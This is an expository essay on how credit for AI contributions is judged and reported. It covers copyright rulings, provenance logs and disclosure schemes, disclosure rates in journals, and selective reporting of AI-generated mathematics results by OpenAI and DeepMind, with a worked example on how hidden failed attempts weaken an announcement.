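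The computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to register a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming his AI system as its only author and writing that the picture was "Created autonomously by machine", according to the law firm Sterne Kessler. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court agreed in March 2025 that an author must be human. Bomboy (2026) reports in *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright* that the Supreme Court declined on 2 March 2026 to hear the case. The appeals court's decision stands, but the Supreme Court has not ruled on whether an author must be human.

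Thaler's case provides limited evidence about AI. He had built the system and set it running, so he had made some difference to the picture. But he had written on the copyright application that no human was the author, so the courts didn't have to decide whether his own work might have been enough. They ruled that a machine cannot be the author. Allen's case is about how much a person has to do to be one.

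In January 2025 the office did register an image made entirely of AI-generated pieces, *A Single Piece of American Cheese*. Kent Keirsey made it by selecting one region after another and having a program fill each of them in, and a video recorded the process. The registration covers his selection and arrangement of the pieces but not the pieces themselves. Eldagsen also had a program redraw parts of his picture, so the office might recognise more human authorship in *The Electrician* than in Allen's image, depending on what Eldagsen could document.

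The copyright test is useful because officials apply it to real works and have to give reasons. But it tests only whether a person created enough of the expression in a work, which leaves out several things that matter to AI's contribution. The Supreme Court ruled in 1991, in a case about a telephone directory, that hard work alone does not earn copyright, so Allen's weeks of prompting do not help him unless they gave him control over the picture. The test also ignores quality, so a dull poem receives the same protection as a great one.

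The copyright test also does not measure what would have happened without AI. Under American rules, Kudan would probably have to exclude ChatGPT's lines from her claim if they were more than trivial, but she could claim the rest of the novel. ChatGPT's part in conceiving the story would not affect her claim, because copyright does not protect ideas. Separating Lennon's voice from the piano would not make the software an author of "Now and Then". Both works would pass the test easily, even though the song would probably not exist without AI, and the novel might not either.

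The human contribution needed for copyright also varies by country. In November 2023 the Beijing Internet Court recognised a man's copyright in a picture he had made with the program Stable Diffusion, because he had chosen and adjusted the prompts and settings. The US Copyright Office would probably have refused to register the picture.

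## Prompts, logs and disclosure statements as evidence of who did what

Kent Keirsey could show the US Copyright Office how he had made his picture because he had a video of the process. Most people who work with AI don't film the process, but many have a provenance record, meaning the prompts, logs, drafts and notes that show how a result or work came about. If this record is complete and outsiders can see it, it is usually the most direct evidence of who did what.

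### What a full record can show

Prompts show what people told the model. If a mathematician types in only the statement of a problem and the model replies with a proof, the mathematician did not supply the key idea during that session. If the mathematician also suggests looking for a counterexample, part of the solution came from them. Dated prompts and replies also show who mentioned an idea first.

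The model's exact version matters because a company may replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. Knowing the version lets other people with access to that model repeat the work. It also helps them check for contamination, since a model whose training ended in March cannot have learned from a paper that appeared in June. The model might still have found the paper online, so a full record lists every source it opened. In the Navier–Stokes case, such a list would show whether OpenAI's agents had opened Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers.

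Failed runs show how reliably a model can do something and how selective people were afterwards. In *Generative AI in Publishing* (2026), an account of a panel of journal editors, the panellist Glickman warns that trying several models and then picking an output can distort statistical conclusions. If three models analyse the same data and the researcher reports only the one that found an effect, the evidence looks stronger than it is.

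Drafts show how much people changed a model's output. The outside mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof did not have the model's original output, so they could not judge how much work had gone into tidying the proof.

A complete record may be too long for anyone to read, especially if thousands of agents worked at once. *Generative AI in Publishing* suggests that for work with many rounds of prompting, an honest summary may be more informative than an incomplete set of prompts. But readers then have to trust whoever wrote the summary, often the person or company claiming the credit.

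### What a log leaves out

The day after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, Woit's *A Modest Proposal* (2026) called on mathematicians to borrow a rule from experimental science, that anyone who gets a result with AI agents should explain in detail how they did it. Woit wanted OpenAI to disclose which agents and training data it had used, what prompts it had given and when.

A reader of his blog objected that nobody asks this of human mathematicians, whose best ideas may come to them while they take the bins out. The objection is good if the only question is whether the proof is correct. But a company that says its model produced the proof is also making a claim about how the proof was found, and the proof alone is poor evidence for that claim.

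Woit asked for the training data, among other things, but logs don't contain it. A log records what happened during a session, and the model may have learned a useful idea months earlier. Logs of OpenAI's September runs therefore could not settle whether Buckmaster and Alpöge's sessions had helped to train the model, and the same limit applies in the dispute over Anthropic's enzyme system. Even a full list of training documents would show only that the model could have learned from a paper, not that it would have failed without it.

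A log also doesn't show where a user's ideas came from. A chemist may type in an idea that she got from another chatbot or a colleague, and the log will make it look like her own. The mathematician Peter Shor, commenting on Woit's post, recalled someone who described a problem and a general approach to a researcher at another university. The researcher soon posted a similar result, and there was little anyone could do to set the record straight.

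The largest gap in this evidence is that it doesn't show what would have happened without the AI. A log may prove that the model supplied the decisive step, but the user might have thought of it soon afterwards. Records from before the AI became involved can be more helpful. Lupas's laboratory had tried and failed for ten years to determine a protein's structure, and that history is much better evidence of the difference AlphaFold made than a log of the session in which it succeeded.

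If a prompt is on record, other people can rerun it with a hint removed, or give it to an older model, and see whether the result still appears. But they need access to the model, and many of the best-known results of 2026 came from unreleased models.

### The mathematicians' advisory group

OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (21 September 2026) that the model behind its Navier–Stokes proof had also resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The company had approached several mathematicians about an external advisory board. They instead formed an independent group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine unpaid members include Gowers and Wood. Hairer (2026) adds in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* that, apart from ordinary confidentiality, the members have signed nothing that limits what they can say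 in public.

AGMAI asked mathematicians how AI companies should release AI-generated mathematical results and received more than 600 replies. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (29 September 2026) states that a "clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations. A plurality can be fewer than half, and the group collected replies through an open form on its website, so they are not a representative sample.

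The document opens by asking AI companies to stop testing advanced mathematical problems on proprietary models that other scientists cannot use. Everything after that is advice for companies that do it anyway. If a mathematician fully understands a result, that person should publish it in the usual way, with a preprint, peer review and talks. For results that nobody yet understands, the group wants the company to publish:

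- the name of the model and the prompts;
- the chain of thought, which is the text a model writes while working on a problem, at least in summary;
- the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing;
- an account of how the company came to use AI on that particular problem.

A company that releases many results at once should also explain how it chose the problems and how many others of similar difficulty its models failed to solve. The group strongly encourages companies to release the unedited outputs too. It also wants formal proofs where possible, repositories that no AI company controls, and money to help mathematicians understand the results.

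These requests match the gaps in earlier announcements fairly closely. For instance, an account of how OpenAI came to work on Navier–Stokes has to include the rumour. The group's list omits training data, but it sensibly asks the company to search the literature for related ideas and cite the papers that introduced them, even if the model found the ideas independently. Earlier authors then get credit without anyone having to prove what the model learned from them.

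On 6 October OpenAI released its 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the company had consulted the group and drawn on its recommendations, and that future releases would have better citations and clearer writing. OpenAI put the papers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, while it continued to look for a community-run repository. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports the company's statement that most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent. That would mean little guidance during the work, but a single prompt can be very long, and OpenAI published the prompts for only a few of the results.

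The Association for Human Mathematics, which opposes such releases, accused OpenAI of ignoring the advisory group's central request, since all of the results came from an internal model (AHM, 2026). However, OpenAI had announced more than 100 of its solutions eight days before the group made that request. The practice has since continued at OpenAI and at Anthropic, whose December paper on the invariant subspace problem also came from an internal model.

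### Schemes for individual papers

Journals usually ask researchers who use AI only for a short disclosure statement, which can be nearly useless. Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, describes reviewing for SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. The conference required authors to disclose AI use, but its policy was so vague that even among well-intentioned authors, only a few gave enough detail to help reviewers. Of the 42 papers in his pile, at least 12 were poor and relied heavily on AI. In one case, the authors admitted that they had never read their own submission.

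Several researchers have proposed more systematic ways to disclose AI use. *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work* (Bianchini and Coroama, 2026) adapts CRediT, a list of 14 roles, such as methodology, software and supervision, that many journals use to show what each author did. The adapted version, CRediT-AIR, scores AI's involvement in each role from 0 (none) to 5 (the AI did the work largely on its own). Bianchini and Coroama applied it to their own paper and gave AI 2 for conceptualisation, 3 for writing the first draft, and 0 for supervision and for obtaining funds.

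Tian and Narayanan instead divide the work by stage, asking authors to describe AI's role in formulating the problem, solving it, checking the solution and explaining it. When they classify other people's papers this way, they put an asterisk beside each judgement they had to infer because the authors had not stated it. This helps readers distinguish guesses about AI's role from documented facts.

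Eigner, Süli and Hollós (2026), in *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute*, propose a "dialog report", which authors would compile from the log after finishing the work. It counts the messages, both from people to AI and from AI to people, that changed the next technical step, the scope of the work or the standard for accepting a result. For each turning point, where the next answer would have been different without a particular message, the report quotes that message and lists the human and AI contributions side by side. It gives no overall figure for AI's share.

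In the *PLOS Biology* article *AI-assisted research needs a decision record, not just a disclosure*, Trattner (2026) criticizes journals for asking whether researchers used AI but not which choices it shaped. He proposes that researchers keep a short record while they work. This helps because people may remember an AI's suggestion as their own once they know it worked.

An invented example shows how much the choice of scheme matters. Two ecologists want to know why fewer swifts nest in their town. They ask a model for possible causes, and it lists ten. They pick building repairs, which can close the gaps where swifts nest. The model writes code to compare repair permits with nest counts and reports a strong link. One ecologist remembers that volunteers checked fewer streets in wet years, and when the model corrects for this, the link is half as strong. The model then suggests comparing winter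 repairs with repairs in the breeding season, and the result becomes the paper's main finding.

Under CRediT-AIR, the ecologists might give AI a 4 for software, a 2 for methodology and a 0 for investigation, since volunteers counted the nests. The highest score goes to the code, which any competent programmer could have written. The suggestion that made the paper is somewhere inside the 2. In a dialog report it is much easier to find:

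| Turning point | Human contribution | AI contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a cause | Picked building repairs | Listed ten possible causes |
| Correcting for wet years | Noticed the missing counts | Changed the code |
| Comparing seasons | Accepted the suggestion | Suggested the comparison |

The ecologists would count one change of course from AI to people and one or two from people to AI, depending on whether they count picking a cause from a list. Eigner and colleagues want authors to state their counting rule and give both totals in such cases. The ecologists could also use a decision record to explain why they rejected the other nine causes.

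The dialog report is the best of these for finding the decisive step, but it takes the most work. Eigner and colleagues did not try it on the worked example in their paper. The report also cannot show whether the ecologists would have compared the seasons anyway. If one of them had already planned the comparison without mentioning it, AI would get credit in the report for an idea that made no difference.

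### How many people disclose

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) examined 5,114 leading journals and found that about 70% had an AI policy, nearly always one requiring disclosure. It also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed using AI to help with writing. The rate was rising but was still only 0.43% in early 2025.

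Disclosure rates are higher in some fields. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) found disclosure statements in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% of those from 2025. *AI and the research assistant* (Fourie, 2026) found them in about one in six recent economics working papers from universities, central banks and similar institutions. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (Mohapatra and Pruthi, 2026) reports rates of 40% for papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% for papers submitted to ICLR 2026, both computer science conferences.

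These differences partly reflect how publishers ask for disclosure. In the engineering sample, 7.0% of Elsevier's articles from 2025 had a disclosure statement, compared with 1.4% of Wiley's and none of the American Chemical Society's. Elsevier asks authors for a separate declaration, and its authors are unlikely to use AI five times as often as Wiley's.

Even where most authors disclose AI use, they tend to leave out the uses that matter most for judging AI's contribution. Mohapatra and Pruthi asked 109 computer scientists which AI uses researchers most need to declare. Proposing hypotheses, developing theories and generating artificial data ranked highest, and editing for readability ranked near the bottom. In the papers themselves, authors most often declared polishing text and editing code.

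Fourie's own statement is more detailed than most. Gemini 4 Argon drafted the text, Claude Fable edited it and coordinated the revision, and GPT-6 Astra helped with the code and with checking documents. But the statement doesn't show whether any of them suggested the idea for the study.

### How many people use AI without saying so

Researchers estimate undisclosed use by looking for words and patterns that are common in AI text. For early 2025, He and Bu estimate that roughly 17% of papers had statistical signs of AI use, about 40 for every one that disclosed it. They also found that AI-like text had spread about as fast in journals with an AI policy as in journals without one. Their method works on large groups of papers and cannot distinguish light polishing from writing whole passages, so many of the 40 may have had little to declare.

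Newspapers show a similar gap between AI use and disclosure. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) used the detector Pangram on 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025 and found that AI had apparently written all or part of about 9% of them. In a sample of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors had not disclosed using AI.

Text analysis also misses much AI use. *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026), a study of the journal *JAMA Network Open*, found that its detector flagged only 40% of the papers whose authors said they had used a language model. In Fourie's economics papers, disclosure and AI-like prose rarely overlap. A detector classified only about one in seven of the papers that disclose AI use as AI-like, and only about one in eight of the papers it classified that way disclose AI use.

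This is probably because about four in five of the economists' statements mention coding, data work, literature searches or analysis, which can't be detected in the prose. Similarly, if the ecologists had written every sentence of their paper themselves, a detector would find nothing, even though AI had suggested the main comparison. Estimates from text are therefore better evidence of who wrote the sentences than of who had the ideas.

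### The penalty for admitting it

Authors have a reason not to disclose their use of AI. Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research*, cite a finding that readers rate a manuscript 0.32 points lower on a five-point scale when they learn that AI helped with it. They argue that voluntary disclosure can't work well under these conditions, because it disadvantages the author while the benefit goes to science as a whole.

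Similarly, in the arts, *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that people tend to credit unlabelled works they like to humans, whoever or whatever made them. It also cites evidence that people lower their opinion of a work if they learn afterwards that AI made it. But as *Know Your Author* (2026) points out, much of the research on this penalty compares different works by people and by AI, so some of the lower ratings may be due to the works themselves. A fair test would show everyone the same text and change only the label.

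Disclosing a little help from AI may do no harm. Mohapatra and Pruthi describe an experiment in which readers rated paper abstracts that carried different statements about who had written them. Readers rated abstracts written by a person and edited by AI highest for clarity, and those written entirely by AI lowest for quality and trust. When there was no statement, readers speculated about the text's origin.

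*Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) reports that AI systems that review papers react in much the same way. None marked a paper down for AI assistance, some did when an AI agent had run the experiments under the authors' review, and all did when AI had done all the work. If human reviewers behave similarly, authors will be most tempted to hide AI's role when it was largest.

Unlike users, AI companies have an incentive to overstate AI's share, because a famous result is better advertising if the model seems to have produced it alone. For example, OpenAI originally claimed in August that there had been no progress for a decade, but Scientific American reported that experts' findings contradicted this. In general, users are more likely to understate AI's share and developers to overstate it, but there are exceptions. The art collective Obvious exaggerated AI's part in its portrait because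 that helped to sell it, and some companies market AI as an assistant.

These errors mostly affect different work, so they don't cancel out. Developers announce solutions to famous problems, while most undisclosed use is in ordinary papers, articles and books. Public statements therefore probably exaggerate AI's part in celebrated results and understate its part in ordinary work.

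## Selective reporting by developers and users

Selective reporting means publishing successes and leaving out failures, costs or human guidance. Accurate announcements can still mislead if people make them only when an AI system succeeds. Adamczewski and Bloom call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator", where the denominator is the number of problems or works attempted.

### How failures disappear

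Liam Price, who worked with Kevin Barreto on Problem 728, later solved a 60-year-old Erdős problem with a single prompt to GPT-5.4 Pro. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* notes that he is 23, has no advanced training in mathematics and has a ChatGPT Pro subscription. Anyone with the same subscription could have tried this. Nobody knows how many people gave the model an open problem and got nothing useful, because people seldom write about failed attempts.

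A failed attempt is hard to make interesting because it doesn't show that the problem is beyond the model. The user may have written a poor prompt, or the model might have succeeded on the next run. Companies have a further reason not to report failures, since doing so would make them look worse than competitors who hid theirs. *GPT-5.2 Pro Independently Proves 45-Year Number Theory Conjecture* paraphrases Terence Tao's view that neither individuals nor AI companies have an incentive to report that a tool made no progress. Tao adds that such a report would probably not spread as widely on social media as a success.

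Results pass through several rounds of selection. Companies test unreleased models on open problems during development and decide which results to publish. OpenAI described the contents of its August 2026 announcement as "a selection of ten results", according to the text reproduced by Human Progress. Journalists and social media users then choose which announcements to cover or share.

People who check their results carefully tend to announce them later. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an AI agent on hundreds of Erdős problems, then spent weeks examining the answers. The agent found a counterexample that settled Problem 397. Before DeepMind published, other people found the same counterexample using GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic. Someone then noticed that the problem was a variant of one from China's 2012 team selection test for the International Mathematical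 Olympiad. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, write that they are content to cede priority. A group that cared more about priority would have announced the result before searching the literature.

Delays in reporting can also waste researchers' time. DeepMind's agent had already found the old solution to Problem 333 when Barreto posted his proof on Christmas morning. If DeepMind had published a list of problems that turned out to be already solved, he could have spent the time on another one.

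Corrections may not reach everyone who saw the original news. In January 2026 The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reported that Neel Somani had used the model on Problem 281, and that Tao called this "perhaps the most unambiguous instance" of AI solving an open problem. By the end of the month, Feng and colleagues had listed Problem 281 among the announced results that turned out to be redundant with the literature. Tao had found the model's proof "rather different" from earlier ones, so Somani may still have obtained a new proof of a known result.

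### What hidden attempts do to an announcement

Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether a new model is strong or weak. A strong model solves each problem of a certain kind with probability 0.10, and a weak one with probability 0.005. The model's developer announces one solution.

If the forecaster knows that the company made only one attempt, the solution is good evidence that the model is strong, because a strong model is 20 times as likely as a weak one to succeed on a single attempt.

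Now suppose the company secretly tried 400 problems and would have announced a solution if it had found at least one. A strong model would almost certainly solve at least one, since its probability of failing on all 400 is 0.9^400, or practically zero. A weak model would fail on all of them with probability 0.995^400, or about 0.135, so it would solve at least one with probability of about 0.865. The announcement now favours "strong" by only 1/0.865, or about 1.16 to 1, although the published solution is just as correct as before.

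| Attempts | Chance of at least one success, strong model | Chance of at least one success, weak model | Odds in favour of "strong" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.5% | 20 to 1 |
| 10 | 65% | 4.9% | 13 to 1 |
| 50 | 99% | 22% | 4.5 to 1 |
| 100 | almost 100% | 39% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 400 | almost 100% | 87% | 1.16 to 1 |

A forecaster who starts out thinking the model is equally likely to be strong or weak would give it about a 5.3% chance of solving the next problem. After one success in one known attempt, the forecaster should be 95% confident that the model is strong, and the forecast rises to 9.5%. After a success from 400 hidden attempts, that confidence should be only 54%, and the forecast rises only to 5.6%.

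In practice the forecaster doesn't know how many attempts the company made. Suppose it is equally likely to have made one attempt or 400. The odds are then about 1.26 to 1, much closer to the odds for 400 attempts than to the odds for one. A company that had tried only once would probably have had nothing to announce, so most announcements come from companies that tried many times. Unless someone states the number of attempts, a forecaster who reads about a success should assume there were many.

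The attempts may also be spread over many people. Imagine that 20 research groups each try a weak model on 20 problems. Each group has about a 10% chance of at least one success, so about two of them will probably have something to publish. Both can honestly report one success in 20 attempts, which favours "strong" by about 3 to 1. The other 18 groups publish nothing. Together the groups had about two successes in 400 attempts, as expected from a weak model, whereas a strong one would have had about 40. So it isn't enough for people who succeed to disclose their failures unless people who never succeed report theirs too.

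If the company had instead disclosed one success in 400 attempts, the forecaster could almost have ruled out a strong model. The same solution can therefore be good evidence that a model is strong, almost no evidence, or overwhelming evidence that it is weak, depending on what the reader knows about the other attempts. A forecaster should change their mind only slightly when a company announces a success without saying how many attempts were made, and much more when somebody publishes the results of every attempt.

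### Attempts at the Erdős problems

A few people do publish failures. Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven run *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, a website that collects AI attempts, mostly by GPT-5.2 Pro, at Erdős problems and at questions from MathOverflow, a forum for professional mathematicians. Reviewers can give an attempt labels such as incorrect, trivial, partial, already known or accepted. Another label, "technicality", is for an answer that fits the wording of a problem but not its intended meaning.

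The site also marks some attempts as "solved", but this means only that the model's output claimed a solution, so counting them would measure how often the model claims success. According to The Decoder, the real success rate in January 2026 was 1 to 2%, mostly on easier problems. With more than 600 Erdős problems unsolved at the time, even that rate could produce six to twelve solutions, enough for a news story every few days for a month.

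Tao made a similar estimate for mathematics in general. He thought 1 to 2% of open problems were simple enough for that month's AI tools to solve with minimal human help, according to The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*.

Tao also set up a public wiki to track AI contributions to the Erdős problems. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted the wiki's entries up to 30 June 2026. It found 57 problems listed under standalone AI work, where people had no significant involvement and nobody had identified comparable earlier literature. Another 116 were listed under collaboration between people and AI, and 77 under literature searches.

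The wiki's entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results, its categories overlap, and a problem can move from one category to another when someone finds an earlier paper. The first figure therefore doesn't mean that AI solved 57 problems by itself. The wiki is useful for finding out what kinds of work people have done with AI, but it doesn't record how many problems people tried, so nobody can calculate a success rate from it.

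#### From 700 problems to one

DeepMind's study of January 2026 is the most informative of these records because it gives a number for each step. The company ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on its Gemini model, from 2 to 9 December 2025 on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia's built-in checker, which looks for errors in proposed solutions, rejected the answers to 488 problems and passed 212 as possibly correct.

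Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant area, then quickly cut the 212 to 27 that deserved close study. Specialists examined those and consulted outside experts when they were sure a solution was correct but unsure whether it was new. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade, for example because the question was open-ended.

| Step | Number remaining |
|---|---|
| Problems attempted | 700 |
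| Answers that passed Aletheia's checker | 212 |
| Answers that people could grade | 200 |
| Technically correct answers | 63 |
| Correct answers to the intended problem | 13 |
| Apparently new solutions, some of them partial | 5 |
| Apparently new solutions to a whole problem | 2 |

Of the 200 answers that people could grade, 137 were fundamentally flawed, even though the checker had passed them. Another 50 were correct but mathematically meaningless, because they solved a problem that Erdős had not intended. Sometimes Bloom's website or Erdős himself had left something out of the problem statement. More often, Aletheia had not been given the site's definitions and had interpreted a technical term differently.

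Eight of the 13 meaningful answers were not new. For five problems, Aletheia found a published solution, and for three it produced its own solution, but people later found an earlier one. The remaining five seemed new. That number fell from nine as the team searched the literature and showed the solutions to outside experts. Three of the five solved only part of a problem, and one of the other two followed immediately from published results.

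Feng and colleagues tentatively describe the remaining problem, 1051, as slightly non-trivial and of mild wider interest. Mathematicians later worked with AI to generalise the solution, and the result became a research paper. Feng's team judges that none of the five solutions would have made a paper on its own.

A less careful company could have announced that its AI had correctly answered 63 open problems, a success rate of 9%. By the strictest standard it solved one, or 0.14%. Even the middle figure of 13 out of 700 is not a success rate for proofs, as *From Solvers to Research* points out, because it mixes new solutions with old ones that the model located, and because some of the 700 problems were not really open. The counts may also be too low, since people did not grade the 488 answers that the checker rejected and may have missed a few good ones.

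Feng and colleagues published these figures in full on Tao's advice. They think the figures bear on the common claim that AI is accelerating science, which people often support with cases where AI finished a task faster than a person would have. Such cases omit the time people spend checking wrong answers, finding subtle errors and searching for earlier work that a model may have reproduced without credit. In this study, the longest step was finding out whether the correct solutions were new and answered the intended question. An estimate of AI's causal contribution should subtract what the mathematicians could otherwise have done with their time.

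### OpenAI's release of October 2026

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 papers in 372 groups of results and said it had posed about 4,000 problems to its internal model. The number of groups is about 9.3% of the number of problems. OpenAI had not said how many problems it posed for its ten results in August.

Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) went through the release four days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI says that 63% of the groups fully solve their problem and another 27% solve special cases. That makes about 234 full solutions, or 5.9% of the problems posed. Complete Lean proofs accompany 42% of the groups, which is about 156, or 3.9% of the problems posed.

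None of these percentages is exactly a success rate. OpenAI selected and combined the model's outputs before publishing them, and a single group can contain a main theorem, its consequences and alternative proofs. The 9.3% figure is too low if some groups answer more than one problem, and too high if it counts partial progress as success. Correcting for both would require the outcome of each of the 4,000 problems.

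Even so, the disclosed total makes the release much better evidence than a list of successes would have been. In the earlier example, a weak model that tried 4,000 problems would solve about 20 and a strong one about 400. OpenAI's 372 groups are close to the strong model's total, and even the roughly 156 with complete Lean proofs are far more than the weak model would solve.

The problems were also not mainly obscure, unlike many of the Erdős problems AI had solved by January. Leech and colleagues judge at least three of the results to be at "Fields Medal level", after the most famous prize in mathematics. One was a large step towards the Riemann hypothesis, which a proof found with AI settled the following month. Only 78 of the 372 groups, or 21%, are counterexamples.

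#### Corrections

Lean has checked the logic of the results with formal proofs, but when Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI acknowledges in its repository description, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* reports that OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two relied on.

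OpenAI also revised 14 other papers. Some had faulty proofs, others needed clearer assumptions, and one needed an updated citation. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal in mathematics at this level. The 17 papers make up 2.4% of the release, but that includes only problems found within days, before anyone could have read all 722 papers.

Liu (2026), in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, reports a much worse result: OSVerify, an AI agent that looks for errors in proofs, found mistakes in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. But Liu belongs to the group that built OSVerify, and the figure comes from a table of "selected results" comparing the group's systems with ordinary models. The group had less reason to include a preprint in which OSVerify found nothing. "Mistake" can also mean anything from a misprint to a fatal gap. The true error rate for the papers without Lean proofs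 could be well above 2.4%, but it can't be estimated from 11 selected papers.

#### Prompts for ten results

Leech and colleagues found that only ten of the results came with the prompts OpenAI had used, along with condensed summaries of the model's reasoning. Outsiders can therefore check how much guidance the prompt contained for fewer than 3% of the groups. The ten are also a poor guide to the other 362 unless OpenAI chose them at random.

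#### The earlier figure of 45%

Leech and colleagues also compare the October rate with the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement, citing a post on X by Elliot Glazer for the earlier figure. The two rates are for different sets of problems, so the drop does not show that the model had become worse.

The choice of problems can greatly change a model's success rate. Suppose a model solves 50% of easier problems and 5% of harder ones. It will solve 45.5% of a set in which nine out of ten problems are easier, but only 9.5% of a set in which one out of ten is. OpenAI's two rates could differ for this reason alone. A company can disclose every failure and still report an impressive rate by choosing easier problems, so a denominator is much more useful if the reader also knows how the company chose the problems.

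### Costs that leave out the failures

OpenAI states that the average result in its October release took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. That average leaves out unsuccessful attempts. If those took equally long, the company used about 32 hours for each group of results it published. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result, which would rise to about $1,100 to $11,000 with the failures included.

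Reported costs often cover only successful runs. *OEIS Open* (2026) tested models on 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of number sequences, with a limit of $50 per conjecture. GPT-5.5 resolved 26% of them, at an average cost of $6 each, counting only the runs that succeeded. If every failed run had used its full $50, total spending would have been nearly $150 per resolved conjecture.

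*h1* (2026), a paper about a theorem-proving system of the same name, reports cost only for successes, as did an earlier paper on a system called AlphaProof Nexus. All 16 runs on Erdős Problem 125 ended in errors, so the paper reports no cost for that problem, though it does count those runs as failures in its success rates. Adamczewski and Bloom include the failures in their cost, which is roughly $10,000 for each open problem solved.

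The cost of a successful run is still useful to someone who knows a model can solve a problem and wants to repeat the result. Someone trying a new problem should expect to pay for failed runs too.

### Does the denominator matter?

When a problem is so hard that a weak model would almost never solve it by luck, one success shows what AI can do, and hidden failures matter little. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* calls the best mathematical results "an existence proof" that AI can make highly significant contributions to research. In the earlier calculation, the weak model had one chance in 200 of solving each problem, so 400 attempts were usually enough to produce a success. If it had one chance in a million, 400 attempts would give it only about a 0.04% chance of a single success, and an announcement would favour the hypothesis that the model is strong by about 2,500 to 1.

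OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a good example. The company has disclosed that it tried all the open prize problems and a few others, so the proof came from a small set of attempted problems.

A single success shows that AI can do something, but not how often it can do something similar, which is partly why Epoch AI wants a fixed set of problems. A mathematician deciding whether to spend a month working with a model needs to know whether it succeeds on one problem in ten or one in a thousand. The difficulty of a problem also does not rule out contamination or human guidance, because a weak model could produce a very hard proof if its training data contained the main idea or an expert user supplied it.

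Public criticism removes some false successes from the record, but it does not add the missing failures. Kevin Weil deleted his post about the ten Erdős problems after people pointed out that the solutions were already in print, criticism of OpenAI's August results appeared within a week, and the October withdrawals made the news. These were all flaws in something a company had announced. When a model fails on a problem in private, there is no public claim to criticize.

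Fear of embarrassment may make companies less open. By disclosing that it had posed 4,000 problems, OpenAI let critics say that its model had failed on about nine out of ten. A company that published the same 372 groups without the total would have avoided that criticism.

Unannounced failures become public when someone else gains by publishing them. Liu lists several problems on which OpenAI's models gave a wrong proof, an incomplete proof or no proof, alongside the successes of his group's own systems on the same problems. These failures are real but as carefully chosen as the successes in a company's announcement. Someone who read only Liu's table would probably underestimate OpenAI's models.

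A third reply is that AI's successes are undercounted because many people use AI without saying so. There is good evidence of hidden use, and AI has probably contributed to more theorems than any public list shows. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a catalogue of claims to have solved open problems with AI, does not present its records as a definitive count of the problems AI has solved.

However, people who hide their use of AI also hide its failures. Suppose a mathematician privately asks a model to prove 20 lemmas, uses the one proof that works and mentions none of this. One success and 19 failures then go unreported. Adding the attempts of 1,000 such mathematicians to OpenAI's October figures would raise the number of successes from 372 to 1,372 but lower the success rate from 9.3% to 5.7%. The real private success rate could be higher or lower than the 5% in this example. Hidden use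 is therefore a good reason to think that AI's total contribution is larger than it looks, but not that AI succeeds more often than the published success rates indicate.

Adding public lists together would also count some of the most famous successes several times. Many of the problems in *The Gold Rush in AI4Math*, including the unit distance problem (number 90 on Bloom's website), appear in other collections.

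## Tests in which the problems are fixed in advance

The organisers of a test can measure a success rate, which a list of successes can't provide, by naming the problems before any AI system tries them and reporting the result for each one. If they also set a budget and run the systems themselves, without human help, they remove four of the five unknowns in a typical announcement: the failures, the cost, the human guidance and how other models would have done. Choosing the problems carefully reduces contamination but can't rule it out. A test of AI systems alone also doesn't show what people would have achieved without them.

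### First Proof

Fixing the problems is not enough by itself. In *First Proof* (February 2026), Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten questions from their own research. They had short proofs of the answers but had never posted them, and they kept the proofs encrypted for about a week while anyone could try the questions.

Entrants ran their own systems. OpenAI tried an unreleased model on all ten questions and said afterwards that at least five of its proofs were probably correct. It had also thought its proof for Problem 2 was correct, but changed its mind after reading comments from the organisers and other mathematicians.

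OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company got these proofs. The model, which was still in training, solved two of the problems at first and, in OpenAI's estimation, at least three more as training went on. Staff sometimes suggested that it retry strategies that had looked promising, and asked it to expand some proofs after experts commented on them. For some problems, they picked the best of a few attempts.

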